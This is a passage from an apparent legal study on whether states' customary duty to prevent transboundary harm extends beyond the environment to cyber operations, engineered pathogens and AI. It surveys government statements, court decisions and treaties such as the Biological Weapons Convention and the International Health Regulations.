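The Prevention Articles do not require states to share a border, and they also apply away from land. The Commission's commentary includes damage to another state's ships or platforms on the high seas, a point that the Institute of International Law (2023) repeats in its own study. This defeats one part of the objection, in which critics describe the doctrine as a law of neighbours, like the rules on nuisance between adjoining landowners, and conclude that it cannot govern a danger that reaches every continent. Distance alone would not exclude a pathogen that escapes in one hemisphere and kills people in the other.

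The articles do require the harm to affect a place or thing under another state's jurisdiction or control, so they don't cover harm to the open ocean itself or the air above it. In August 2025, the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists, adopted a resolution on such areas at Rabat, based on reports by Jutta Brunnée and Nico Schrijver. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* sets out a duty to prevent significant harm to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace.

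Advocates of the extension would welcome much of it. States owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so it applies even without an injured neighbour. Risk includes a low probability of disastrous impacts, including long-term ones. States must assess a proposed activity when there are "plausible indications" that it may cause harm, and must notify all other states if the assessment shows a risk. Due diligence extends to private operators, and it includes precautionary measures where the harm could be serious or irreversible.

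But throughout, the resolution protects the environment, which the Institute defines as the Earth's living and non-living natural elements, such as water, air, soil, animals and plants. The commission that prepared the text had a broader title, on harm prevention rules for the global commons, but the adopted resolution has the word "environment" in its title. Human rights appear in the preamble, as something that environmental harm may impair.

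The resolution gives critics only limited support. Almost nobody lives in the places it covers, so the Institute had little reason to discuss epidemics or hospital computers, and leaving them out does not mean it rejected including them. The Institute also cannot make law, and the resolution's preamble calls for the "progressive development" of the rules, the usual phrase for going beyond existing custom. Still, the resolution is some evidence against the other side, because experts sympathetic to a wide duty of prevention extended it in 2025 to places that belong to no state but not to other kinds of harm. Under the resolution's definitions, it would count as harm if a laboratory virus wiped out the seals of the high seas, but if the same virus killed the crew of a passing ship, the ship's flag state would have to rely on the Prevention Articles.

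## Thin state practice and deduction from general principles

Critics of the extension say that states have not accepted the rule on transboundary harm outside environmental law. Customary law requires that acceptance, even if a rule is sensible and worded broadly enough to cover pathogens and software.

### The environmental rule's own record

Some of the doubts were first raised about the environmental rule itself. In "Pollution by Analogy" (1971), the American international lawyer Alfred Rubin questioned how much general law anyone could draw from the Trail Smelter award. Thomas Merrill returned to the shortage of precedent in "Golden Rules for Transboundary Pollution" (1997). Governments and scholars regularly affirmed a duty that very few decisions supported.

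The record has grown little since. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had built a road along the San Juan River without first assessing the danger to Nicaragua. But Nicaragua, like Argentina in Pulp Mills, failed to prove significant harm. Trail Smelter is still almost the only case in which an international tribunal has made a state pay for pollution that drifted across a border.

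Lawsuits are a poor measure of state practice, though, because governments usually settle disputes over transboundary harm or negotiate treaties about them. The Court has also treated the environmental duty as custom since 1996. The objection still applies to the Court's method, because it declared the duty to be law without surveying what states did. A proponent may ask why a duty covering pathogens should require more practice than one covering smoke did. One answer is that in 1996 the Court could at least draw on Principle 21, which governments had adopted at Stockholm and repeated at Rio, whereas they have adopted nothing of that standing for epidemics or AI.

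The Nuclear Tests cases, decided in 1974, concerned transboundary harm from a catastrophic technology. Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to rule that France's atmospheric nuclear tests at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia, were unlawful, partly because fallout was landing on their territory. France then announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The Court held, by nine votes to six, that this promise bound France and left nothing to decide, so it never ruled on whether customary law prohibited the tests.

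Several judges gave their views anyway. Sture Petrén of Sweden saw no customary ban on atmospheric tests and thought China's explosion of a powerful bomb was enough to refute the idea. André Gros of France pointed to Australia's own record, which included support for British tests on Australian soil. Federico de Castro of Spain, dissenting, argued by analogy from Trail Smelter that if a state can demand an end to a neighbour's noxious fumes, it can also demand an end to radioactive fallout. Four other dissenters wrote jointly that whether a customary rule existed was a legal question that the Court should have heard.

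Petrén looked at what states did, de Castro reasoned from a principle, and they reached opposite conclusions. Petrén's evidence is more relevant to a ban on testing than to a duty of care, since a state could be free to test and still have to protect its neighbours from the fallout. But the pattern he noticed in nuclear testing recurs with newer technologies, where the states that carry on a dangerous activity are often the ones that have not accepted a rule against it.

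### Induction and deduction

Critics of the extension say that its proponents have only deductive arguments, which apply a rule that states already accept to facts that nobody had in mind when the rule formed. The textbook test of practice and *opinio juris* is inductive, inferring a rule of custom from what states have done and said about a subject.

The Court has left some room for deduction. In the 1984 Gulf of Maine case, on the maritime boundary between Canada and the United States, a chamber of the Court said that lawyers should test for customary rules by induction from extensive and convincing practice, not deduce them from preconceived ideas. But in the same sentence it mentioned a limited set of norms that secure the coexistence and vital cooperation of states, and it did not apply the inductive test to those. A duty not to let one's territory become a source of serious harm to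 others is a reasonable candidate for that set.

Lawyers routinely apply accepted rules to new facts. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the UN Charter's provisions on force cover any use of force, whatever the weapon. It did not first look for state practice accepting that those provisions applied to nuclear weapons in particular. The commentary to the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying custom similarly allows cautious deduction as an aid, particularly where a possible rule operates against the background of a more general rule that itself rests on accepted practice.

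Deduction therefore works when the general rule already covers the new facts, but it cannot settle a dispute about the rule's scope. The Corfu Channel rule is broad in the relevant respect because it applies whenever a state knowingly permits violations of other states' rights, whatever means are used to commit them.

The International Court of Justice has stated the duty to prevent significant harm as a duty about the environment. To deduce a duty about AI from it, a proponent must first use state practice to show that the environmental duty is one instance of a wider duty. The sentence by Eagleton that the tribunal approved in Trail Smelter is not limited to the environment, but it is one scholar's opinion.

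A proponent might turn instead to general principles of law, a source of international law separate from treaties and custom. The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), a set of draft conclusions, describes two kinds, both of which depend on recognition by the community of nations. One kind comes from national legal systems. To establish such a principle, a lawyer must show that it is common to national laws and court decisions across different regions of the world and compatible with the international legal system. The other kind forms within the international legal system, and the community of nations must have recognised the principle as intrinsic to that system.

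Most legal systems restrain landowners from injuring their neighbours, but a worldwide comparison of national laws would probably yield little more than the *sic utere* maxim, which does not establish whether a government must license a laboratory or consult the countries downwind. A second kind of general principle, formed within the international legal system, depends on recognition rather than practice, but recognition is no easier to find where powerful states object. Some governments reject this category altogether. The UAE Mission to the UN has objected that the category lacks support in state practice, case law and scholarship.

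Even where a general principle exists, its role is modest. Under the draft conclusions it can serve as a basis for substantive obligations, but lawyers mainly turn to general principles when other rules leave an issue unresolved. Engineered pathogens and AI fit that description fairly well, so a proponent could in theory rely on a general principle. The proponent would still have to show that national legal systems share the principle, which requires comparing those systems and not just quoting a Latin maxim.

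### What governments say about cyberspace

The best-documented attempt to apply the duty to prevent transboundary harm to a new technology concerns cyberspace. The General Assembly has had information security on its agenda since the late 1990s, and about two dozen governments have published legal views on due diligence.

The UN texts do not impose a legal duty. In 2015 a group of governmental experts agreed, as a voluntary, non-binding norm, that states should not knowingly let anyone use information technology on their territory to break international law. According to UNIDIR, a later group's 2021 report explains that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or if another party has notified it in good faith. The state should then take feasible steps to stop the activity, but it need not monitor everything on its networks.

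From 2021 to 2025, a working group open to all UN members discussed the subject. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, describe a disagreement that continued through all its sessions. The European Union, Australia, Japan and others thought existing law was sufficient and wanted to work out how it applied. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and others wanted new binding rules to fill gaps. Brazil and the Philippines saw no contradiction between the two approaches.

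At the group's final session, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that the draft report did not adequately reflect the discussions on due diligence, according to Digital Watch, a service that follows internet policy. Because the group works by consensus, a few objecting members can keep a subject out of its report. The limited coverage therefore does not show that most states reject the duty, but proponents cannot cite the UN process as evidence that states accept it. In June 2026 UNIDIR still considered the legal status of due diligence an open question, along with what knowledge it requires and what level of harm triggers it.

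National statements are more informative. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* quotes most of them at length. The exception in the table below is Argentina, which *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) lists among the sceptics based on a 2020 statement at the UN.

| Government | Does a duty of due diligence bind states in cyberspace? | Qualification or reason |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Yes, as custom | Covers non-state hackers as well as proxies |
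| Netherlands (2019) | Yes, as an obligation in its own right | The harm must be serious but need not be physical |
| Japan (2021) | Yes | The outer limit of the duty is unclear |
| Norway (2021) | Yes, as custom | No general obligation to prevent cyber operations |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes | The duty to prevent significant transboundary harm applies too |
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Only if the state has knowledge, and within its capacity |
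| Canada (2022) | Still studying the matter | Expects a state that knows of an attack to act |
| New Zealand (2020 and 2025) | "Not yet convinced" | Any duty should require actual knowledge |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No, practice is insufficient | States themselves called the norm non-binding |
| United States (2021) | Has not found practice to support a general duty | A state that receives notice "must take reasonable steps" |
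| Israel (2020) | No | Environmental rules do not carry over easily |
| Argentina (2020) | Sceptical | |

The number of states that have described the duty as binding depends on how regional organisations are counted. Seventeen have done so individually, counting the twelve that CCDCOE names plus Austria, Costa Rica, Denmark, Ireland and Romania. A few of these are generous readings. Australia, for instance, says only that a state "should" take reasonable steps. The African Union's common position adds another 54 UN members.

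The Council of the European Union adopted a declaration on international law in cyberspace on behalf of all its member states on 18 November 2024, ComplexDiscovery reports. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* presents the declaration as a sign of growing agreement on due diligence, among other subjects. Counting every EU member as a supporter brings the total to 86 of the UN's 193 members. Six governments are sceptical or undecided, and about a hundred have taken no clear side. The count excludes Thailand and South Korea, whose 2025 positions are part of a group that CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* describes as covering due diligence.

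Judged only by the number of states, the objection is weaker than it was in 2020 or 2021, when most of the sceptics wrote. But 86 states are not a majority, and most of them belong to two blocs. The doubters include the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, which have some of the most advanced cyber capabilities in the world. The North Sea Continental Shelf cases give particular weight to the practice of states whose interests are specially affected. Victims of cyberattacks are arguably specially affected too, but the doubters are also among the main victims.

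Most of this evidence also consists of statements, while Israel's complaint is about conduct. In the text that the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, Israel says that computer emergency teams in different countries voluntarily exchange information and help each other with incidents. It sees no widespread practice beyond that, and none that rests on a belief in legal obligation. The complaint is not decisive, because official statements can count as practice as well as *opinio juris*. It would be much weaker if governments began to say publicly that they had shut down a server because the law required it.

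### What the supporters have accepted

The supporters agree on only a narrow duty. Nearly all of them quote or paraphrase Corfu Channel, and they would require a government to take reasonable steps to stop an operation that violates another state's rights if it knows, or should know, about the operation. Several add that the victim must suffer serious consequences. Extending the law to laboratories and AI developers requires a duty to assess risks or consult other states before anything has gone wrong, which few supporters mention.

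Norway says there is currently no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. The African Union follows Corfu Channel in refusing to presume that a state knows of acts on its territory merely because it controls that territory. Ireland accepts a preventive element, but only where a state is aware of an identifiable risk that particular people intend to do harm. It adds that states do not yet agree on how far prevention goes.

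Three statements give proponents of the extension stronger support. Finland told the UN in 2020 that states must not knowingly allow activities on their territory that seriously harm other states, "whether using ICTs or otherwise". Norway applies due diligence wherever hazardous activities create a risk of transboundary harm, "regardless of the nature of the activity". Only Costa Rica accepts everything the extension requires. It treats the duty in the Prevention Articles as custom, applies it beyond the natural environment whether or not the activity is lawful, and extends it to non-physical harm such as online incitement. All three statements express *opinio juris* for a general duty, which would cover pathogens and AI systems as well as hacking.

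The climate proceedings that ended in the Court's 2025 opinion may offer more support. Oyarzábal notes that several states argued there for a duty of due diligence that extends beyond environmental harm and has no threshold of significance. They were arguing about the climate, so it is hard to know how many would accept the same duty for their own laboratories or technology companies.

The sceptics come close to agreeing with supporters of a binding duty on what a government should do after a warning. The American statement says that a notified state "must" act, even though it does not treat this as an obligation. New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) updates a 2020 statement, and due diligence was one of three areas that the government reconsidered, according to MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International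 Law* (2025). New Zealand remained unconvinced that a binding cyber duty exists, but added that it would expect a state to respond, in proportion to its capacity, to a credible notice that a wrongful act had come from its territory.

The United Kingdom argues that states cannot yet have accepted a customary rule, relying heavily on the fact that they called the 2015 norm voluntary and non-binding. Canada concluded that the same texts do not rule out a binding duty. Canada's reasoning is better, since states can endorse a voluntary standard while leaving open what the law requires. But because states labelled the norm voluntary, it cannot be used as evidence that they believed themselves bound.

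### Kenny's objection and the patchwork reply

Jack Kenny sets out the critics' argument in "Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law" (2024). He argues that due diligence is a standard of care within particular primary rules, each with its own conditions, rather than an independent duty. For example, a state must take care to protect the foreign embassies it hosts, but that rule does not establish how much care it owes to foreign computer networks. A duty for cyber operations would need its own state practice and *opinio juris*, and Kenny finds them insufficient.

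Coco and de Souza Dias accept the first half of this argument and reject the conclusion. They also think that due diligence is best understood as a standard of conduct, and they blame the label for an all-or-nothing debate in which either a rule called "cyber due diligence" exists or states owe nothing. In their view a patchwork of existing duties already applies:

- The Corfu Channel duty not to knowingly allow acts contrary to other states' rights.
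- The duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, even from lawful activities.
- The duty to protect human rights within a state's jurisdiction.
- Duties under the law of armed conflict, such as taking precautions to protect civilians.

They argue that general rules of international law cover every kind of state activity unless a more specific rule displaces them. On this view, a new technology does not require new state practice, and sceptics must show that cyberspace is an exception. They themselves find no such exception. They also point to states that have actively supported such duties online, including the United States, which recognised a duty to prevent cybercrime in 2011. In the same year, the Council of Europe recommended that its members take reasonable measures against significant transboundary disruption of the internet.

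This argument answers New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which deny in their statements that a *cyber-specific* duty has formed, because if a general duty exists, nobody has to prove a specific one. It does not answer the United States, which doubts in its statement that due diligence is a general obligation at all. A rule can apply to a new field by default only if it was already general, so the argument depends on how broad the two duties at the top of the list are.

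The reply succeeds for the Corfu Channel duty, because the Court framed that duty generally and the cyber statements confirm that many states still read it that way. It is harder to defend for the second duty, the no-harm rule. Coco and de Souza Dias present this rule as a general one that protects persons, property and the environment, but Trail Smelter, the Prevention Articles and Pulp Mills, which they cite in support, do not settle that it is general. The Council of Europe's text helps, but it is a recommendation. Costa Rica's statement, which came two years after their article, supports them better than most of the evidence they had.

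The International Law Commission may eventually decide how much due diligence practice can carry over from one field to another, and at least one member, Oyarzábal, wants it to go slowly. He warns that most of the detailed practice comes from environmental law, and that carrying it into general law could distort it. He recalls that the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, stopped its study of due diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields.

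He suggests that the no-harm rule could serve as the broad foundation, with due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. The prevention principle, with its threshold of significant harm and its impact assessments, would be the form the rule takes in environmental law. A proponent of extending the law could then argue that a general duty covers pathogens and AI, but could not assume that this duty requires impact assessments.

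### Practice on pandemics

Every government acts against epidemics, so state practice should be easier to find in this area. The legal scholar Huang looks for it in conduct under the International Health Regulations, a binding instrument of the World Health Organization (WHO) with 196 parties. Each party must maintain the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, and must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. These obligations resemble the environmental duties of assessment and notification. During COVID-19, states almost everywhere also imposed quarantines and travel controls, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on solidarity and on access to medicines. Huang infers from this evidence that a customary duty is emerging, though perhaps not yet complete.

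The difficulty is *opinio juris*, as Huang concedes. A state that notifies the WHO because the Regulations require it to is obeying a treaty, which does not show that it believes custom would require the same thing. The treaty's wide membership makes this problem harder to solve. The American jurist Richard Baxter observed in 1970 that the more states join a treaty, the harder it becomes to learn what custom requires apart from it, because fewer states remain outside the treaty whose conduct could show it. The Regulations have 196 parties, so hardly any such states remain.

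Much of the conduct also has the wrong purpose, because the doctrine concerns what a state of origin does to protect others. Governments ordered people to wear masks mainly to protect their own residents, and a state that quarantines arriving passengers is defending itself against harm from abroad. Controls on departing travellers would be better evidence, although a government may also impose those for its own reasons.

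Compliance has also been poor. By 2019 about two thirds of the parties had not reached a demonstrated or sustainable level of preparedness. Poor compliance does not disprove a rule, particularly when many of the states concerned lack money. But custom requires reasonably consistent practice, and here states were consistent only in what they did at home once an outbreak had reached them. Many neglected the preparation that would protect other countries.

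Huang falls back on the argument that the Court itself has often been relaxed about proof. It recognised the environmental duty largely by assertion, and it could do the same for pandemics on the strength of the Regulations. This may well predict how a sympathetic court would reason, but it is weak evidence of what the law is before the court rules. Stronger evidence would be a government saying, in a protest or a pleading, that another state had broken a customary duty of prevention separate from the Regulations.

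### Practice on AI

Governments have often discussed the dangers of AI but have said little about their existing legal duties to each other. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China, the European Union and more than twenty other countries agreed that advanced models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and that many of the risks are international and call for cooperation. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. Neither text is binding or mentions an existing duty of states to protect other states from their own AI developers.

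The United States has since moved further from accepting such a duty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The statement does not directly deny a duty of care, since a state can oppose an international regulator and still accept that duty. But together with American doubts about due diligence in cyberspace, it makes it hard to assume that the United States, home to the leading AI companies, regards the duty as legally binding (*opinio juris*).

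China is more supportive of international governance, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But proposing a new body does not show whether custom already requires states to regulate. China's statement on cyberspace is more relevant, because it provides that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for activities that "undermine national security or interests". This is broader than Corfu Channel in that it protects interests as well as rights, but it still applies only if the state knows of the activities.

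The one binding treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024 to make AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe it as the first of its kind and note that neither it nor the EU's AI Act specifically addresses existential risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, and the Trump administration revoked it. National laws can count as state practice, but these measures pursue domestic or regional aims, and a government that can repeal its rules at will has given little sign that it thinks international law requires them.

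Israel says that environmental due diligence works because a state usually controls or oversees the source of the harm, such as a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This sceptical argument helps proponents here, because a company that trains a large model in its own data centre is more like the power plant than like an anonymous hacker. A government can find, license and inspect the company, as it can a high-containment laboratory. The comparison weakens once a company publishes a model for anyone to download. It is a good argument that states could accept the duty for AI, and it removes one of Israel's reasons for refusing, but it does not show that any state has accepted the duty.

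### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because they do not rely mainly on the law of transboundary harm. They begin with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures to prevent serious or irreversible damage. They distinguish risks that scientists agree on, risks that scientists accept but cannot quantify, and threats whose existence scientists dispute. They put human extinction through AI in the last group and argue that precaution was developed for such threats too.

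They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law that now applies beyond environmental matters, including to existential risks to humanity. The right to life in human rights law obliges states to take positive steps against threats to life as well as to refrain from killing. They conclude that this right, interpreted in light of precaution, requires governments to regulate AI now, before anyone can prove the danger.

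The objection also applies to arguments that start from precaution, because international courts have been cautious about its legal status. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal identified only a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. In Pulp Mills the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might help to interpret the river treaty, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof.

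Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of law, which subjects it to a different test that is still not easy to pass. They can point to its adoption in many national legal systems, including American and European law. But the Commission's draft conclusions require a comparison that is wide and representative of the world's regions, and then proof that the principle can be carried over into international law. If the principle is instead said to have formed within international law, the community of nations must have recognised it as intrinsic to that system. Most of the evidence for that is environmental, so the scope of precaution is disputed, as is the scope of the no-harm rule.

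The precautionary principle also requires less than it seems to. Its best-known form, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, only bars governments from citing scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. The obligation to act has to come from another rule, which for Druzin and colleagues is the right to life.

That second step is the stronger one because it rests on a treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life and has more than 170 parties, including the United States. A claimant who relies on it does not have to show what states generally believe about AI. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, said in 2018 that the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state may breach it even if nobody dies. The committee's comments carry authority but do not bind states. China, one of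 the two leading AI powers, has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so a claimant would have to rely on custom there.

States owe human rights duties mainly to people within their own jurisdiction. New Zealand said in its 2025 statement that it is unsettled when a state exercises jurisdiction through cyber means over people outside its territory. This limit hardly matters for extinction, because a threat to everyone on earth also threatens residents of the developer's country, and a government that regulates to protect them protects everyone else too. It matters much more for lesser disasters. If an AI system trained in one country is likely to cause deaths only in another, the victims may have no claim under the Covenant against the first country.

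The right to life therefore gives most states a duty that does not depend on proof of a new custom. This duty differs from the one in the doctrine of transboundary harm because a government owes it first to individuals, and it does not give neighbouring states the rights to notice and consultation in the Prevention Articles. The Human Rights Committee also requires a threat to be reasonably foreseeable, whereas experts dispute whether the threat Druzin and colleagues describe exists. Their argument needs precaution to cover a disputed threat, and whether states have accepted precaution for AI is again a question about state practice.

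## Displacement by arms control and health treaties

Governments have negotiated over germ weapons, nuclear reactors and epidemics for decades, and critics of the extension argue that the resulting treaties show how far those governments agreed to be bound. A general duty of care, they argue, would change those terms in favour of states that asked for more obligations and did not get them.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports the argument. The 1972 treaty has no inspectors. In the late 1990s its parties worked on a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and admit visitors, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. If customary law already required governments to assess the dangers of their laboratories and share the results with other states, those states would gain part of what the protocol would have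 given them.

Lawyers frame the objection as one of *lex specialis*, but critics tend to rely only on the part of that principle under which a specific rule prevails over a general one. Under the other part, a specific treaty only guides the interpretation of the no-harm rule, which remains in force.

### Setting a general rule aside or filling it in

The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), the conclusions of a study group chaired by Martti Koskenniemi, distinguishes relationships of interpretation from relationships of conflict. In a relationship of interpretation, lawyers apply both rules together and use one to clarify, update or modify the other. In a relationship of conflict, the two rules lead to incompatible results and a judge has to choose between them. The Commission's longer study similarly treats *lex specialis* sometimes as an application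 of the general rule and sometimes as an exception to it.

Suppose custom requires a government to take reasonable care over laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and a treaty lists the ventilation, training and inspections such laboratories need. A court would use the list to decide what reasonable care means. Now suppose custom requires the government to warn its neighbours about a new laboratory, while a treaty entitles it to keep the laboratory secret. These rules conflict, and between parties to the treaty the court would normally apply the treaty.

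The study group had good reasons for preferring the specific rule, which is more concrete, often takes better account of the circumstances, and may reflect more closely what the states wanted. The group also noted that most international law is "dispositive", meaning states may agree to depart from it. The exceptions are peremptory norms such as the ban on genocide, and few lawyers count the no-harm rule among them. Critics are therefore right that a treaty could displace the no-harm rule, but they still have to show that a particular treaty does.

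The usual test comes from the commentary to Article 55 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility, which it finished in the same year as the Prevention Articles. One provision displaces another only if the two actually conflict or the states have shown "a discernible intention" that one should exclude the other; dealing with the same subject is not enough. Article 55 itself deals with the consequences of a breach and gives way to any special rules that govern them. Its commentary explains *lex specialis* more broadly, and the International Court of Justice applied that explanation to states' primary obligations in 2025.

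Two older judgments give critics little support. In the Right of Passage case of 1960, between Portugal and India, the Court held that a practice the two governments had accepted prevailed over any general rules, but that practice governed the very passage in dispute. In *Nicaragua* the Court remarked that a state should not normally bring a claim under custom "if it has by treaty already provided means for settlement" of that claim. This remark concerns how a state pursues a claim, and the Court held in the same judgment that custom continues to apply separately from treaty law, even where the two have identical content.

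Proponents need the study group's ninth conclusion, that special law does not normally extinguish general law. General law becomes "fully applicable in situations not provided for" by the special law. Critics answer that negotiators sometimes provide for a situation by choosing not to regulate it. The reason for a treaty's silence therefore matters a great deal, and it differs from treaty to treaty.

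### Environmental duties in the Nuclear Weapons opinion

The best-known judicial treatment of how a general duty applies alongside a more specific body of law is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). Some governments had argued that environmental law, including Principle 21, made any use of nuclear weapons unlawful because the effects would cross borders. Others replied that environmental treaties applied mainly in peacetime and did not mention nuclear weapons, and that reading a ban into them would damage confidence in international negotiations. Critics of the extension make much the same objection today.

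In paragraph 29 the Court affirmed the general obligation to respect the environment of other states. In the next paragraph it asked whether environmental treaties impose "obligations of total restraint during military conflict", rather than whether they apply during a war. The Court did not think that the treaties could have deprived a state of its right of self-defence, but it held that a state must take the environment into account when judging what is necessary and proportionate in pursuing a military objective.

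The Court treated the right to life in much the same way. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing and continues to apply in wartime, but the law of armed conflict, as "the applicable *lex specialis*", determines whether a particular killing in combat is arbitrary.

This treatment left the environmental duty in place but removed most of its practical effect. A presentation from PNND (2026), a network of parliamentarians who favour nuclear disarmament, calls the Court's approach innovative but describes environmental law as "perhaps not yet on an equal footing" with humanitarian law and arms control law. Critics could predict that officials would likewise weigh a duty to prevent catastrophic harm and then do what the specific treaties allow.

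That prediction is reasonable for deliberate use in war, but it fits peacetime accidents poorly. The environmental duty yielded to a right of self-defence that the UN Charter expressly preserves, and no treaty gives a government a comparable right to run a leaking laboratory. Due diligence also requires reasonable care, not total restraint, so the conflict that worried the Court would seldom arise.

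The judges also had to decide what to infer from treaties that regulate a weapon without banning its use. Opponents of nuclear weapons cited the treaties limiting possession, deployment and testing as evidence of an emerging ban. Defenders argued that because the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts that five states have nuclear weapons, it must also accept that those states may sometimes use them.

The International Court of Justice adopted neither inference. It thought the treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one. It then examined custom and found governments too divided to show *opinio juris*. It did not treat the specific treaties as exhaustive, because it went on to apply the general principles of humanitarian law, although no treaty had extended them to nuclear weapons by name. It concluded that using such weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict,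 but could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

The critics find support in one passage, where the Court observed that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction "by specific instruments", such as the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. This suggests that governments prefer to deal with catastrophic technologies one at a time and by express agreement. But the passage concerns bans on weapons, whereas a duty of care would not ban anything. The Court also said that states had negotiated each treaty "in its own context and for its own reasons", which makes it harder to infer a single decision from the treaties together.

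### The climate treaties and custom

In the proceedings that led to the 2025 opinion, some governments argued that the three climate treaties displaced all other law on the subject. They said the treaties reflected "a series of careful compromises" that other sources of law could not alter. According to *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, an article on Earth.Org, most of these governments were from industrialised countries with high emissions.

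The International Court of Justice rejected the argument. It began from the presumption that lawyers should, as far as possible, read several rules on one issue as "a single set of compatible obligations". It then applied the test from the Article 55 commentary.

The Court said it "cannot find any actual inconsistency" between the climate treaties and the other relevant rules. The preambles of the Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement mention other rules and principles, so the parties had recognised that other law would play a part. The Court also found nothing in the treaties' object and purpose to suggest that they were meant to replace that law. It accepted that negotiators had carefully built "a calibrated set of interrelated rules", but held that this did not by itself indicate such an intention. The parties knew the legal background and "could have expressed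 a possible intention to displace other rules". *Lex specialis* therefore did not lead to "a general exclusion" of other international law.

This reasoning puts the burden of proof on whoever claims displacement. A treaty does not displace custom merely because it was hard to negotiate or does not mention custom. Critics of the extension must show either that a clause excludes custom or that a government could face a situation where it cannot obey both the treaty and custom. Jutta Brunnée notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that the judges agreed unanimously on the opinion's operative part.

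The opinion also gives the treaties considerable influence over the customary duty that survives beside them, because their standards help to identify how much diligence custom requires. A state that complies with the treaties fully and in good faith probably also "substantially complies" with its customary duties, although the Court refused to treat compliance as conclusive. A state outside the treaties may meet its customary duties by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not cooperate in this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies satisfy custom. Brunnée emphasises that the customary standard of care in turn guides the reading of the Paris Agreement.

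This result gives proponents of the extension modest support. If the same approach held for reactors or laboratories, a government that complied with the relevant treaties would have a good defence under customary law. The duty would matter mainly for governments that had not joined a treaty and for dangers that no treaty addressed.

Critics can still distinguish the climate case. Participants there generally agreed that custom requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, but disputed whether that duty covered climate change. For pathogens and AI, whether a customary duty exists is itself in doubt. The Court's summary of the arguments refers to "the general nature of the no harm principle", from which the Court had derived the environmental duty, and cites Corfu Channel. That passage may only report what governments had argued, although proponents would like to treat it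 as the Court's own view. The opinion makes an existing customary duty hard to displace, but it cannot be used to show that such a duty exists for pathogens or AI.

### What each treaty regulates

Antoniazzi (2022), in *CBRN Events and International Environmental Law*, surveys the law on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies, focusing on harm to the environment as distinct from injury to people or property. States made much of this law piece by piece after major accidents, and she calls the result "a patchwork of regimes that often lack coherence", with both overlaps and gaps. A gap in such law may mean only that the relevant accident had not happened yet, so it is weaker evidence of a deliberate decision than an omission from a single comprehensive code would be.

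| Treaty | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No germs or toxins without a peaceful justification; each state must prevent others on its territory from having them | Accidents in legitimate laboratories |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | No spread of nuclear weapons; inspections in states without them | Safety of reactors and of existing weapons |
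| Early Notification Convention (1986) | Prompt notice of a nuclear accident that may affect other states | Prevention; compulsory notice of weapons accidents |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Licensing and regulation of civil nuclear power plants on land | Military and research reactors |
| International Health Regulations (2005, amended 2024) | Detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks | Most activities that start outbreaks |
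| Pandemic Agreement (adopted 2025) | Plans to prevent pandemics, including by laboratory safety | What one state owes another if prevention fails |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National defence; most research before release |

### Germ weapons and laboratory accidents

The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to take the measures necessary to stop a terrorist group from growing anthrax. The customary no-harm rule also requires action against the group, so it adds little in this case. But a vaccine laboratory with a peaceful purpose does not violate the convention's ban, even if its seals are faulty.

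Little in the convention suggests that its parties wanted such laboratories to be free of any duty of care. Disarmament diplomats wrote it to abolish a class of weapons. At a review conference in 2006, the parties called for national measures to keep dangerous agents safe and secure in laboratories, which they are unlikely to have done if they had meant to exempt laboratory safety from international law.

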